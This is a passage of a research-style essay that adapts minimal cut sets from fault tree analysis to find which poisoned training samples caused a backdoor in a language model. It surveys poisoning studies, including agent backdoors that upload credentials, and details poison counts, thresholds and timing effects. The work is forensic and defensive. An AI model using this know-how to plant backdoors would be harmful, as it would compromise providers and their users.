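# Minimal cut sets as a model for finding the smallest set of poisoned training samples behind a backdoored model

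## Fault trees, cut sets and backdoored models

A backdoored model is a machine-learning model that behaves normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, which makes it do what an attacker wanted. Attackers usually create the backdoor by adding altered examples to the training data, from which the model learns to respond to the trigger. Suppose a company discovers after deployment that its model is backdoored. It still has the training data and has seen the trigger work, and it now needs to identify which samples caused the backdoor.

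Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) study a case of this kind in *Beware What You Autocomplete*. A provider has fine-tuned a code-completion model (trained an existing model further on more specialised data), and a user reports a prompt for which the model wrote insecure code. The provider has the fine-tuning data and the report, but does not know how the attacker worked or how many samples the attacker planted. In most of the experiments, the attacker planted 20 files among 80,000 clean ones. Gao and colleagues' method tries to flag every planted file, and they count each one it misses as an error. Some of the 20 may have made no difference, so one can also ask how few would have been enough.

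*ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of roughly 800 deliberately backdoored language models for testing defences, assumes an auditor who can inspect a model's weights (its learned parameters) but not its training data. Such an auditor may be able to recover the trigger, but tracing the backdoor to particular samples requires the training set.

In safety engineering, a minimal cut set is a set of component failures that is enough to make a system fail, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. The analogy to backdoored models treats the presence of each training sample as a component failure and the backdoor as the system failure. It combines ideas from two separate literatures and is not an established technique.

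### Fault trees

Minimal cut sets are part of fault tree analysis, which Bell Telephone Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman, an American intercontinental ballistic missile. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson, working with A. Mearns, with devising the method to evaluate the missile's launch control system for the Air Force. The Bell report is dated 15 September 1962. A year later, Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* credited that report with introducing the concept and set out how the missile's contractors should apply it to inadvertent launch. Boeing's worked example defines an inadvertent launch as at least the removal of the silo cover and the ignition of the first stage. It separates the possible causes into three branches: a launch sequence that starts when it should not, random faults that produce the launch events without any sequence, and combinations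 of the two.

The method later spread to nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry. According to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*, engineers use it when designing systems and when investigating incidents.

A fault tree analysis begins by defining the top event, the failure to be explained. In NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) warn that analysts get this step wrong surprisingly often, and advise them to state the criteria for the event explicitly. Their example is a cooling system that succeeds if two of its three pumps start and run for 12 hours. Its top event can be stated as "two pumps fail to start or to keep running for 12 hours", whereas "the cooling fails" would be too vague.

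The analyst works backward from the top event, identifying only the immediate causes at each step, and stops at the basic events, which are the smallest causes the analysis distinguishes. The analyst chooses where to stop based on the purpose of the analysis and the available data. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual, illustrates this choice with a telephone, which an analyst could treat as one part or break down into its screws or, in principle, its molecules.

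Gates connect the events. An AND gate fires when all of its inputs occur, and an OR gate fires when at least one does. A voting gate, written k/N, fires when at least k of its N inputs occur, so an AND gate is an N/N voting gate and an OR gate is a 1/N voting gate.

Ruijters and Stoelinga (2015), in *Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey of more than 150 papers, show how this works on a small computer. The machine has a bus (B), which is the channel between its parts, and a power supply (PS). It has two processors (C1 and C2), of which it needs one, and three memory units (M1, M2 and M3), of which it needs two. The top event is a system failure while the computer is in use. The condition "in use" gets its own letter, U, and enters the tree like a basic event, so that a fault during planned downtime does not count. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the gates are:

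- Top event = U ∧ G2
- G2 = B ∨ G3 (the bus fails, or the computing part does)
- G3 = G4 ∧ G5 (both computing units fail)
- G4 = C1 ∨ PS ∨ G6 (the first unit fails)
- G5 = C2 ∨ PS ∨ G6 (the second unit fails)
- G6 = at least two of M1, M2 and M3 (a 2/3 voting gate)

These lines determine whether the top event occurs for any set S of basic events that have occurred. The structure function φ(S) is 1 if the top event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. For the computer, φ({U, B}) = 1 because a broken bus stops a machine in use, and φ({U, M1}) = 0 because the machine can run without one memory unit.

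### Cut sets and path sets

A cut set is a set S of events for which φ(S) = 1, meaning that the top event happens if every event in S happens. It is a minimal cut set if no smaller set inside it is a cut set.

{U, B} passes this test. Without B, the computer is in use but nothing is broken, and without U, nobody is using the computer, so the tree does not count the broken bus as a system failure. {U, M1, M2, M3} is also a cut set, since a computer in use with no working memory has failed. It is not minimal, because two broken memory units are enough to cause a failure, which makes the smaller set {U, M1, M2} a cut set too.

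Guessing sets and checking them works for a tree of this size. The systematic way, which Vesely and colleagues call top-down substitution, is to start from the top event and replace each gate by its inputs until only basic events remain. For the computer it begins like this:

Top event = U ∧ G2 = U ∧ (B ∨ G3) = (U ∧ B) ∨ (U ∧ G3)

The first bracket has no gates left in it, and there is {U, B}. Ruijters and Stoelinga print the steps up to this point; the remainder is routine. G3 stands for (C1 ∨ PS ∨ G6) ∧ (C2 ∨ PS ∨ G6). Multiplying out gives nine combinations, most of them redundant. "C1 and PS", for example, adds nothing once PS alone is on the list. After the redundant ones go, G3 = PS ∨ G6 ∨ (C1 ∧ C2). Replacing G6 by the three possible pairs of memory units finishes the job:

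| Minimal cut set | Order | What has failed while the computer is in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {U, B} | 2 | the bus |
| {U, PS} | 2 | the power supply |
| {U, C1, C2} | 3 | both processors |
| {U, M1, M2}, {U, M1, M3}, {U, M2, M3} | 3 | two of the three memory units |

The substitution shows that a power supply failure alone stops the machine in use, just as a bus failure does. This is harder to see in the tree, where the power supply sits low down, beneath two units that are supposed to back each other up.

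The order of a cut set is the number of events in it. Analysts usually sort cut sets by order, because fewer failures are generally more likely to happen together. In a worked example of a pressure tank rupture, Vesely and colleagues find five minimal cut sets. The two of order 1 are the failure of a certain relay and the failure of the tank itself, which account for about 86% and 14% of the probability of a rupture. The three of order 2 together account for less than 0.1%. The calculation treats component failures as independent, which they would not be if they shared a cause.

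A cut set is minimal if no smaller cut set lies inside it, even if there are smaller ones elsewhere in the tree. The handbooks' wording can confuse "minimal" with "smallest", since Vesely and colleagues define a minimal cut set as "a smallest combination of component failures" that causes the top event. {U, C1, C2} is minimal because all three elements are needed, but {U, B} is smaller. There can also be more than one smallest cut set, as here, where {U, B} and {U, PS} tie.

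According to the same handbook, if one failure in a minimal cut set does not occur, the top event will not occur "by this combination". It may still occur by another. For example, replacing a broken processor rules out {U, C1, C2}, but the computer is just as vulnerable to a broken bus. Each member of a minimal cut set is therefore necessary for that set to cause the failure, but not always for the failure itself. In the computer example, only U is necessary for the failure, because only U appears in all six sets.

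Minimality is easier to check when the structure function is coherent, meaning that adding basic events never undoes the top event. In symbols, if φ(S) = 1 and S′ contains S, then φ(S′) = 1. Any tree made only of AND, OR and voting gates has this property. To test a cut set, an analyst can leave out one event at a time, putting it back before the next trial. If the top event disappears every time, the set is minimal. There is no need to leave out several events at once, because if a smaller subset were enough to cause the top event, so would any larger set containing it, including one that leaves out only a single event. A set of 20 events therefore takes 20 trials instead of about a million.

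In some systems, called non-coherent, a second failure can cancel the effect of the first. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of a failed safety valve, which can lead to an explosion if the pump is working but not if the pump has also failed. The one-at-a-time check can mislead in such a system, because a set might stop being enough when it loses either of two events but become enough again when it loses both.

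Path sets show how to prevent the top event in the same tree. A path set is a set of basic events such that, if none of them occurs, the top event cannot occur, even if all the other basic events do. It is minimal if it contains no superfluous events. One minimal path set for the computer is {B, C1, M1, M2, PS}, because the computer works as long as the bus, the power supply, one processor and two memory units work. Another is {U}, because a computer that nobody uses cannot fail in use. A path set must include at least one event from every minimal cut set, since any cut set left untouched could still cause the failure.

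For a voting gate the arithmetic is simple. A k/N gate fires at k inputs, so stopping it for certain means holding back N − k + 1 of them. (The rule that Ruijters and Stoelinga print for converting cut sets into path sets has N − k, which is a slip. With the 2/3 memory gate it would mean protecting one unit, and the other two could still fail.)

### Backdoors, triggers and attack success rate

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on defences against backdoors and dates the first attacks to 2017. An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with the training code, editing the weights directly or poisoning the training data. Data poisoning is the method that matters for tracing samples. A poisoned sample is a training example that the attacker has altered or written to plant the backdoor. It typically pairs an input containing the trigger with the target behaviour, the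 response the attacker wants. The attacker may change the sample's label to create this pairing, which makes the sample look wrong on inspection, or may keep a correct label, which makes the poisoning harder to spot.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, write the training set as the union of a clean part and a poisoned part. In their main experiments on language models, the clean part has 20,000 examples and the poisoned part has 200. Training uses the same objective for every example, and the finished model comes with no record of which examples produced which behavior. The trigger need not be a fixed string; Iwahana and colleagues also test backdoors triggered by a writing style or a grammatical pattern.

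Image classifiers provide the simplest example. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) includes a backdoor whose trigger is a patch of three by three pixels. The classifier sorts pictures correctly unless the patch is present, in which case it tends to give the attacker's chosen label whatever the picture shows. The usual measure of a backdoor's effectiveness is the attack success rate, which *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines for classifiers as the fraction of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target label. The first paper's detection experiments, with the patch and other triggers, used only enough poison to reach a rate of about 90%, so even a working backdoor can fail on about one triggered picture in ten.

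For language models, the target behaviour is a kind of text instead of a label. In one experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a model with 6.9 billion parameters writes English until it encounters the trigger, then switches to German. The attack success rate is the share of triggered generations in which the language changes. The paper also reports clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of generations without the trigger in which the language does not change. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs with a string similar but not identical to the trigger, and it measures how narrowly the model has learned the condition.

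Whether a model counts as backdoored depends on the test inputs, the rule for scoring its outputs, and the success rate chosen as a threshold. If an attack succeeds on 85% of test inputs, the model counts as backdoored with a threshold of 80% but not with one of 90%. Iwahana and colleagues study backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They score an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases, so an evasive answer that avoids those phrases counts as compliance. They use 99 test prompts, so one answer changes the success rate by about one percentage point. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues train models to produce gibberish after the trigger. They measure perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and count a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

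High accuracy on ordinary inputs does not help distinguish a clean model from a competently backdoored one, since both would be expected to score well. An ordinary test set contains no triggers, so the hidden behaviour does not show up in the score. The attacker also wants the model to perform well otherwise, because poor performance would attract attention.

A bad benchmark score can be more informative than a good one. *ToxScreen* found that some of its backdoored models deviated widely on truthfulness benchmarks, and that models became broadly susceptible to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to drop its refusals. Side effects like these might prompt someone to look for a backdoor, but they would not identify the trigger, and many ordinary training mistakes can also make a model less truthful.

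## Translating a fault tree into a question about training data

An investigator who has the trigger and the training data can put the problem in the same form as the computer example. Call the samples under suspicion P and the rest of the training data C. For any set S of suspects, define

f(S) = 1 if training on C plus S produces a model with an attack success rate of at least t, and f(S) = 0 otherwise.

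This is a structure function in which the presence of samples replaces the failure of components. The other terms follow from it. In the table, P \ R means the suspects that remain after removing R.

| Fault tree | Training data | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top event | The trained model obeys the trigger at a rate of t or more | f(S) = 1 |
| Basic event | One particular suspect is in the training data | x ∈ S |
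| Cut set | Sufficient set | f(S) = 1 |
| Minimal cut set | Minimal sufficient set | f(S) = 1, and f(S′) = 0 for every smaller set S′ inside S |
| Path set | Removal set R | f(P \ R) = 0 |

The clean data, the model and the training procedure have no rows because the investigator holds them fixed while varying S.

This translation is useful only if two conditions hold. First, retraining on all the data must reproduce the backdoor, so f(P) = 1. If it doesn't, the cause may lie outside the data, for instance in edited weights. Second, training on C alone must produce a model without the backdoor, so f(∅) = 0, where ∅ is the empty set. If that model has the backdoor, some of the poison is still in C, and removing samples from P cannot prevent the backdoor.

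Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, in effect ran both checks on language models that act as agents by issuing commands. From each of about 9,000 conversations they made a benign copy, dated before 2026, and a poisoned copy with an extra command that uploads the user's credentials. The poisoned copies were dated 2026, which served as the trigger. Models fine-tuned on both kinds of copy issued the malicious command on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, while models fine-tuned the same way on the benign copies alone never did.

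### Sufficient for what, and given what?

A claim that a set of samples is sufficient is incomplete unless it specifies the clean data, the model, the procedure and t. Pallakonda and colleagues also trained 161 models with varying numbers of poisoned and benign examples, and counted a backdoor as installed at a success rate of 90% or more. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, and success became common only from about 1,000. Souly and colleagues reliably made models produce gibberish with 250 poisoned documents, though they saw no success with 100. They poisoned the pretraining data, the general text from which a language model first learns, and their target behaviour was much cruder than a hidden command.

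Even within one set-up, f may not have a single value. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models with the same numbers of poisoned and benign samples, changing only the random seed, and the success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Until the investigator fixes the seed or adopts a rule for combining several runs, f(S) is more like a probability than a 0 or a 1.

Adding benign examples kept the backdoor tied to its trigger, although it did not stop the backdoor from being installed. When poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor issued the malicious command on at most 2% of untriggered requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that 2% limit.

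This affects coherence, the property that adding basic events never undoes the top event. If the investigator defines the top event as "the model obeys the trigger and behaves normally without it", adding more poison could turn f from 1 back to 0, because the model would start to misbehave on ordinary requests. The plain definition, based on attack success rate alone, avoids this problem, but it also counts a model that uploads credentials on every request as obeying the trigger. It seems better to accept that limitation and report the untriggered rate separately, since much of what follows depends on coherence.

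The choice of basic event also determines how the event can be undone. In f, the event is the presence of a sample, so the only way to undo it is to delete the sample. In *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks*, Chakarov, Nori and colleagues (2016) correct labels instead. Their running example is a classifier that mistakes a car for an animal because a faulty script labelled all five cars in the training data as animals. Correcting any one label doesn't change the prediction, but correcting several together does.

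They compare this to an election in which 56 people vote for A and 45 for B, so no single vote decides the result. The same election shows why deletion and correction are different interventions. B would have won 51 to 50 if six of A's voters had switched, but 12 of them would have had to stay home for B to win. Relabelling a set of samples may therefore fix a model when deleting the same set would not.

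### Three sets an investigator might want

In most of Gao and colleagues' experiments, the attacker planted 20 files. Suppose, for illustration, that any 12 of them would have been enough to create the backdoor and 11 would not. The smallest sufficient set then has 12 files, the smallest removal set has nine, because removing nine leaves 11, and the full poison set has 20. "Which samples caused the backdoor?" could reasonably refer to any of these sets, depending on who is asking.

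Someone who has to explain the failure wants the smallest set of poisoned files that is enough to produce the backdoor. Anyone with the clean data and the training recipe can check such an explanation by adding the 12 files, training, and seeing whether the backdoor appears. If any one of the files is left out, the remaining files don't produce the backdoor. The size of the set also shows how few poisoned files the attacker could have succeeded with, and so how many a data filter could miss before the backdoor appeared.

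Research on explaining single predictions shows the same preference. A sufficient explanation is a set of input features that guarantees the model's output. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) points out that the whole input always qualifies, so sufficiency alone is of little use. The paper also distinguishes minimal explanations from smallest ones, calling them "subset-minimal" and "cardinally-minimal" respectively.

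Someone repairing the model wants a removal set, and has reason to keep it small if good data is scarce or each deletion needs a justification. *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* (2020) treats this as an optimisation problem, where the goal is to find the fewest training records whose deletion would resolve a user's complaint about a result that depends on a model's predictions. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) gives an algorithm for the version with a single prediction. It also suggests that a person affected by a decision could contest it by arguing that the few samples behind it should not have been in the data.

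For a backdoor, though, removing only the smallest set is a risky repair. In the example, it leaves 11 planted files in place, and adding one similar file would restore the backdoor. The backdoor may also remain when f(P \ R) = 0. If t is 90%, f is 0 even for a model that responds to the trigger 89% of the time. Someone repairing a model should choose a much lower t than someone explaining the backdoor would, and should probably delete every suspect sample that the model does not need.

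Identifying the attacker requires the full poison set. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) searches for this set and proposes combining the flagged samples with records of where each came from, which could point to a dishonest data vendor or a breached server. A planted sample is evidence even if it made no difference to the model. If several parties worked together, missing some samples could mean missing one of the parties. Flagging an innocent sample is worse, since it could lead to a false accusation.

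One of their experiments shows how far this target can be from the other two. The trigger was a pair of eyeglasses worn by the person in the picture, and the method found 97.1% of the poisoned images. Shan and colleagues then repeated the attack without the images that the method had missed. The attack success rate fell by 0.08% on average, against 1.02% when they left out the same number of poisoned images at random. The missed images hardly matter to an explanation or a repair, but any of them could have carried the record that named the attacker. (Shan and colleagues describe their result as a "minimal set" of responsible samples, which sounds like a minimal cut set. They score it against everything the attacker inserted.)

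The full poison set also differs in kind, because it is defined by who inserted the samples. Training cannot reveal this, since f depends only on what the samples do. An innocent sample can appear in a sufficient set or a removal set if it pushes the model the same way the poison does. Yang and colleagues give an example with no attacker, in which a classifier mistook a favourable film review for a negative one. Removing a single training example, an ordinary negative review with similar wording, would have reversed the prediction.

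### How sufficient sets determine removal sets

Four suspect samples, a, b, c and d, might have two minimal sufficient sets, {a, b} and {c, d}, perhaps because each pair teaches the model the trigger in a different way. Seven of the 16 possible subsets would then be sufficient: the two pairs, the four sets of three, and all four together.

Deleting {a, b}, one of the smallest explanations of the backdoor, doesn't prevent it, because {c, d} is still there. To prevent the backdoor, the investigator has to delete at least one sample from each pair, so the minimal removal sets are {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}.

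*BFL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2022), a paper on a logic for querying fault trees, includes a tree with this shape. Its top event, the presence of the COVID-19 virus at a workplace, occurs if an infected worker joins the team and a check fails to detect the infection, or if the team uses an infected object and disinfection fails. Each route needs both of its events, so blocking one event on each route prevents the top event, which gives the tree four minimal path sets.

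A set is a removal set exactly when it contains at least one member of every minimal sufficient set.

*A removal set meets every minimal sufficient set.* Let R be a removal set, so f(P \ R) = 0. Suppose some minimal sufficient set M had no member in R. Then P \ R would contain all of M. Since f(M) = 1, and adding samples to M cannot undo the backdoor if f is coherent, f(P \ R) would be 1. This contradicts f(P \ R) = 0, so no such M exists.

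*A set that meets every minimal sufficient set is a removal set.* Let R be such a set, and suppose that removing it did not prevent the backdoor, so that f(P \ R) = 1. Then P \ R is sufficient. Let M be a sufficient subset of P \ R with the fewest samples. No proper subset of M is sufficient, so M is a minimal sufficient set. But M shares no samples with R, which contradicts the assumption that R meets every minimal sufficient set.

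Only the first half of the rule depends on coherence. If extra samples can cancel a backdoor, breaking every minimal sufficient set still repairs the model, but other removal sets that leave one of them intact may also work. The rule also assumes that both kinds of set are defined with the same t. Lowering t to be safe changes f, and the new minimal sufficient sets may be smaller and more numerous.

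The rule also works in reverse, so the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal sets that share a member with every removal set. In the example, {a, b} and {c, d} each share a member with all four removal pairs, but {a, c} does not, because it has no member in common with {b, d}.

### Hitting sets and Reiter's theory of diagnosis

A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection. Reiter (1987) introduced the term to fault diagnosis in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, which starts from a description of how a system should behave and an observation that contradicts it. A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observation. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would account for the observation. Reiter proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict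 sets.

His main example is a circuit that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should output a sum digit of 0 and a carry digit of 1, but both outputs are wrong. The circuit has two exclusive-or gates (X1 and X2), two AND gates (A1 and A2) and an OR gate (O1). If X1 and X2 were both working, the sum digit would be right, so {X1, X2} is a conflict set. If X1, A2 and O1 were all working, the carry digit would be right, so {X1, A2, O1} is another. The minimal hitting sets are {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}, so either X1 has failed, which explains both errors, or X2 has failed along with A2 or O1.

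Reiter's conflict sets correspond to sufficient sets of training samples, and his diagnoses to minimal removal sets. Any set that contains a conflict set is also a conflict set, because adding assumptions cannot remove a contradiction. The corresponding claim for training data, called coherence, is that a sufficient set stays sufficient when samples are added. Logic does not guarantee this, so an investigator has to assume or test it.

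Reiter's algorithm suits an investigator because it doesn't need a complete list of conflict sets at the start. It treats finding each one as very expensive and asks for a new one only when it has to. For the four samples it would go like this:

1. Look for a minimal sufficient set. Say the search finds {a, b}. Every removal set must then contain a or b.
2. Take out a and search among b, c and d. The search finds {c, d}, so every removal set must also contain c or d.
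3. Take out b instead. There is no need for another search, because {c, d} doesn't contain b and must still be broken.
4. Train once without each of the pairs {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}. The backdoor is absent every time, so all four are removal sets.

That makes two searches and four single training runs. The searches take more compute because a training run gives only a success rate, so finding a minimal sufficient set takes several runs. Reiter instead gets conflict sets from a theorem prover, which can list the components it used to derive the contradiction. Reiter's published algorithm can miss diagnoses under certain conditions, and Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson published a corrected version.

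Machine learning researchers already use this duality, but for input features. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) applies it to two kinds of explanation of a prediction. A "why" explanation is a set of features that is enough to force the prediction, and a "why not" explanation is a set of features that could change it. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives a small example in which the only minimal "why" explanation is features 2 and 3 together, so the minimal "why not" explanations are feature 2 alone and feature 3 alone.

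The duality suggests finding the smallest sufficient set indirectly, by collecting the minimal removal sets and computing their smallest hitting set. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that the equivalent method for input features is often faster than searching for the smallest explanation directly. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but modern solvers manage it in practice. It is unclear whether the speed advantage carries over to training data, because each query there requires a training run, which is likely to take far longer than the hitting-set calculation.

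### What an engineer knows and an investigator doesn't

An engineer who builds a fault tree knows its gates, so they can derive the minimal cut sets by substitution and be sure the list is complete for that tree. An investigator doesn't know the gates, and can find out whether a set of samples produces the backdoor only by training on it and measuring the result. Trying every subset of 20 suspects would take about a million training runs. Coherence reduces this number, because if a set produces the backdoor, so does every set that contains it, and if it doesn't, neither does any of its subsets. Even so, an investigator who has found two minimal sufficient sets usually can't rule out a third.

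Ruijters and Stoelinga describe a fault tree method by Vesely and Narum that fits the investigator's situation fairly closely. It picks random sets of components, treats them as failed and checks whether the top event occurs. If it does, further simulations reduce the set to a minimal cut set. The method needs little memory but many trials, and it may not find every minimal cut set. Running many trials is practical when each one evaluates a formula, but not when each one requires training a language model.

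Another difference is that an engineer's fault tree lists all the ways a system could fail, most of which will never happen, while the investigator is asking about one failure that already has. Every basic event in P has happened too, because every suspect was in the training data. Fault trees can also be used to diagnose a failure afterward. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe converting them into Bayesian networks, which can calculate how likely each component is to have failed, given that the system did. That doesn't help the investigator, who already knows that every basic event happened and wants to know which samples mattered. If several sufficient sets were present, there may be no fact about which of them caused the backdoor.

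Engineers care about small cut sets mainly because they are usually the most likely to occur. That reason doesn't apply once all the events have occurred, since a set of 12 samples is then no more probable than a set of 15. The smaller set is still preferable because it is easier to inspect and shows how little poison would have been enough.

Searches of preprint archives and the wider web found no paper that applies minimal cut sets or fault trees to poisoned training samples. Someone may have had the same idea under another name, since the mathematics is old and simple.

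*Model-Agnostic Explanations using Minimal Forcing Subsets* (Han and Ghosh, 2020) is probably the closest published work. Han and Ghosh call a set of training samples a forcing set if the model would have made a different decision about one input without it. A forcing set is therefore a removal set for a single prediction. To find a small one, they work out how the model would change if it had to give the opposite answer. They then delete the training sample whose fit worsens most between the original model and the altered one, and repeat. In a demonstration with 100 data points, they explained a wrong prediction that the model had made with 74% confidence. The method selected 11 samples when they retrained after each deletion and 13 when they used a faster approximation.

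Han and Ghosh apply the method to data poisoning, among other problems, but they describe its results only as "quasi-minimized", and they look for samples that were necessary for the decision. Whether a set of samples would have been sufficient to produce the behaviour is a separate question. Chakarov and colleagues come closer to answering it with a score called the probability of sufficiency, which estimates how likely one sample's label is to cause an error across many alternative labellings of the data. But they score each sample individually, and a group of high-scoring samples may not be sufficient, let alone minimal.

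## Testing whether a set of samples is enough to cause the backdoor

The basic test of whether a set of suspects is sufficient has five steps:

1. Fix everything except the suspects: the clean data C, the starting weights, the training settings, the rule for ordering the samples, the test inputs and the scoring. Choose the threshold t and the number of runs at this point too. Anyone who picks t after seeing the results can make almost any set look sufficient.
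2. Add the candidate set S to C and train.
3. Measure the attack success rate on triggered inputs that do not appear in the training data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with different random seeds.
5. Combine the runs, using a rule chosen in step 1, and compare the result with t.

Step 3 calls for new inputs because a model might otherwise score well by memorising the poisoned samples. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained command-line agents to run an attacker's command whenever a request mentioned a file path containing "anthropic". After its first stage of post-training, their largest model did so for 92.0% of requests with new paths and 92.2% of those with paths from the poisoned documents. It had evidently learned to respond to the pattern rather than memorised the paths.

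### Turning a success rate into a yes or no

Whether a set of samples is sufficient can depend on how success is scored. Hu and colleagues gave each model 32 attempts at every request and counted a success if at least one attempt produced the command. By that measure, the fully trained 4-billion-parameter models succeeded on 92.7% of requests, while 50.9% of individual attempts succeeded. With t at 80%, the same poison is sufficient by the first measure but not by the second. The first measure suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, and the second is closer to what a single user would experience.

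The choice of t has a similar effect, because several thresholds are reasonable and each gives a different number of samples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports several thresholds for one small language model fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. The attack became statistically detectable with 15 poisoned examples. It succeeded about half the time at a poison ratio of 3.5%, or roughly 20 examples, and the backdoor was saturated by 50.

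Random seeds cause more trouble. The four runs by Pallakonda and colleagues that differed only in their seed each used 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, and their success rates were 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Whether those 2,000 examples were sufficient depends on how an investigator combines the runs:

| Rule | Result | Sufficient at t = 90%? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average success rate | 77.8% | No |
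| Median success rate | 94.1% | Yes |
| At least half the runs reach t | 2 of 4 | Yes |
| Every run reaches t | 2 of 4 | No |

The run at 88.6% is ambiguous on its own. With 1,000 test prompts, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so the model's true rate could be above 90%. The four runs ended with training losses (the error that training tries to reduce) within 0.007 of each other, so an investigator could not have identified the failed run without testing for the backdoor.

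A few more runs would not settle the matter. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that two successes in four runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Even four successes in four are compatible with a rate as low as 40%. Showing with 95% confidence that a set works more than 90% of the time takes 29 successes in a row.

Variation between training runs is a particular problem for minimal sufficient sets, because a set that fails when it loses one sample is likely to be close to the boundary between working and failing, where results vary most. For language models, it is probably more realistic to claim that a set works in most runs and that a noticeably smaller one usually doesn't, and to report both success rates.

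### Order, timing and the amount of data

The function f takes a set, so it ignores the order of the samples, but their order in training can affect whether the backdoor works. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, placing the poisoned samples at the start of the training data, at the end, or at random throughout. Random placement worked best. Placing them at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100 of them, while placing them at the start mostly failed because the clean training that followed gradually removed the backdoor.

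With only 20 samples, however, poison could take effect at the start of training but not at the end. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but they suspect that clean fine-tuning moves the weights to a point where the backdoor is harder to learn. When they used a learning rate that fell during training, poison at the end became much less effective because each update was small by then.

An ordinary fault tree can't express this, because its gates depend only on which events have occurred. The simplest remedy is to keep every sample in the position it had in the original run. If the investigator doesn't know the original order, the next best option is to shuffle the data differently for each seed and treat order as another source of noise.

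Leaving samples out also shortens the training. If an investigator removes 1,000 of the 2,000 poisoned examples in the runs above and still makes two passes over the data, the model gets about 23% fewer updates. The missing poisoned examples or the shorter training might then explain a lower success rate. Pallakonda and colleagues made two passes in every run, so their models with more benign data also trained for longer.

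Fixing the number of updates creates the opposite problem, because the model sees each poisoned sample fewer times as clean samples are added. In an experiment of this kind on images of handwritten digits in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the model saw each poisoned digit about 38 times with no clean digits added and about 8 times with 9,000 added.

An investigator can avoid both problems by replacing each omitted suspect with a harmless sample of the same kind. This keeps the dataset size, the number of updates and the number of passes over each sample constant. But the replacements are extra clean data and may have their own effect. For a dozen files among 80,000, neither the original problems nor this effect is likely to matter much.

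### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

If the poison entered during fine-tuning and the investigator has the model from before that stage, repeating only the fine-tuning is an exact test. This made 161 runs practical for Pallakonda and colleagues. Poison in the pretraining data is harder to test because few investigators can pretrain a large model even once.

As a shortcut in some experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining from saved checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with poisoned batches mixed in. To test whether the starting point mattered, they used checkpoints from about a quarter of the way, halfway and nearly all the way through pretraining. With the learning rate held constant, all three learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches. With the original learning rates, the earliest checkpoint gave noisier results. Resuming from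 a checkpoint therefore seems a fair way to compare candidate sets, although it concentrates into a few steps the poisoned samples that were spread over months of the original model's training.

Substituting a smaller model is riskier because the test can miss poison that is dangerous in a larger one. In the experiment with file paths, the backdoor's success rate after all training was 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for one with 4 billion.

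Testing a model before its training is finished can make a set of samples look more or less effective than it will be in the finished model. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the largest models ran the command for only 30.2% of requests straight after pretraining, but for 92.0% after clean fine-tuning had taught them the format of a conversation. Later training can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo with a backdoor that switched its answers to German, then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. With 100 such examples, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30%. A set that is sufficient at one stage may therefore be insufficient for the finished model, so the test should include every training stage that the deployed model went through.

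Approximate unlearning starts from the backdoored model and adjusts its weights to resemble those of a model that never saw certain samples. To test S, the investigator would unlearn every suspect outside S and check whether the backdoor survived. This takes much less compute than retraining, but the result can be wrong in either direction. The backdoor may survive only because traces of the other samples remain, or disappear because the unlearning damaged the model's behaviour in general.

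A defence by Iwahana and colleagues shows that the second error can happen. They added a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trained the model to refuse when it saw that trigger. This also substantially weakened the original backdoor, even though the two sets of poisoned samples shared no underlying prompts. Different triggers for the same behaviour caused similar changes in the models' internal activity. A backdoor can therefore weaken when training targets samples that played no part in creating it. Substitutes for retraining like this one are useful for choosing which sets to test fully, but a claim of sufficiency should rest on retraining itself.

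### How many samples are enough

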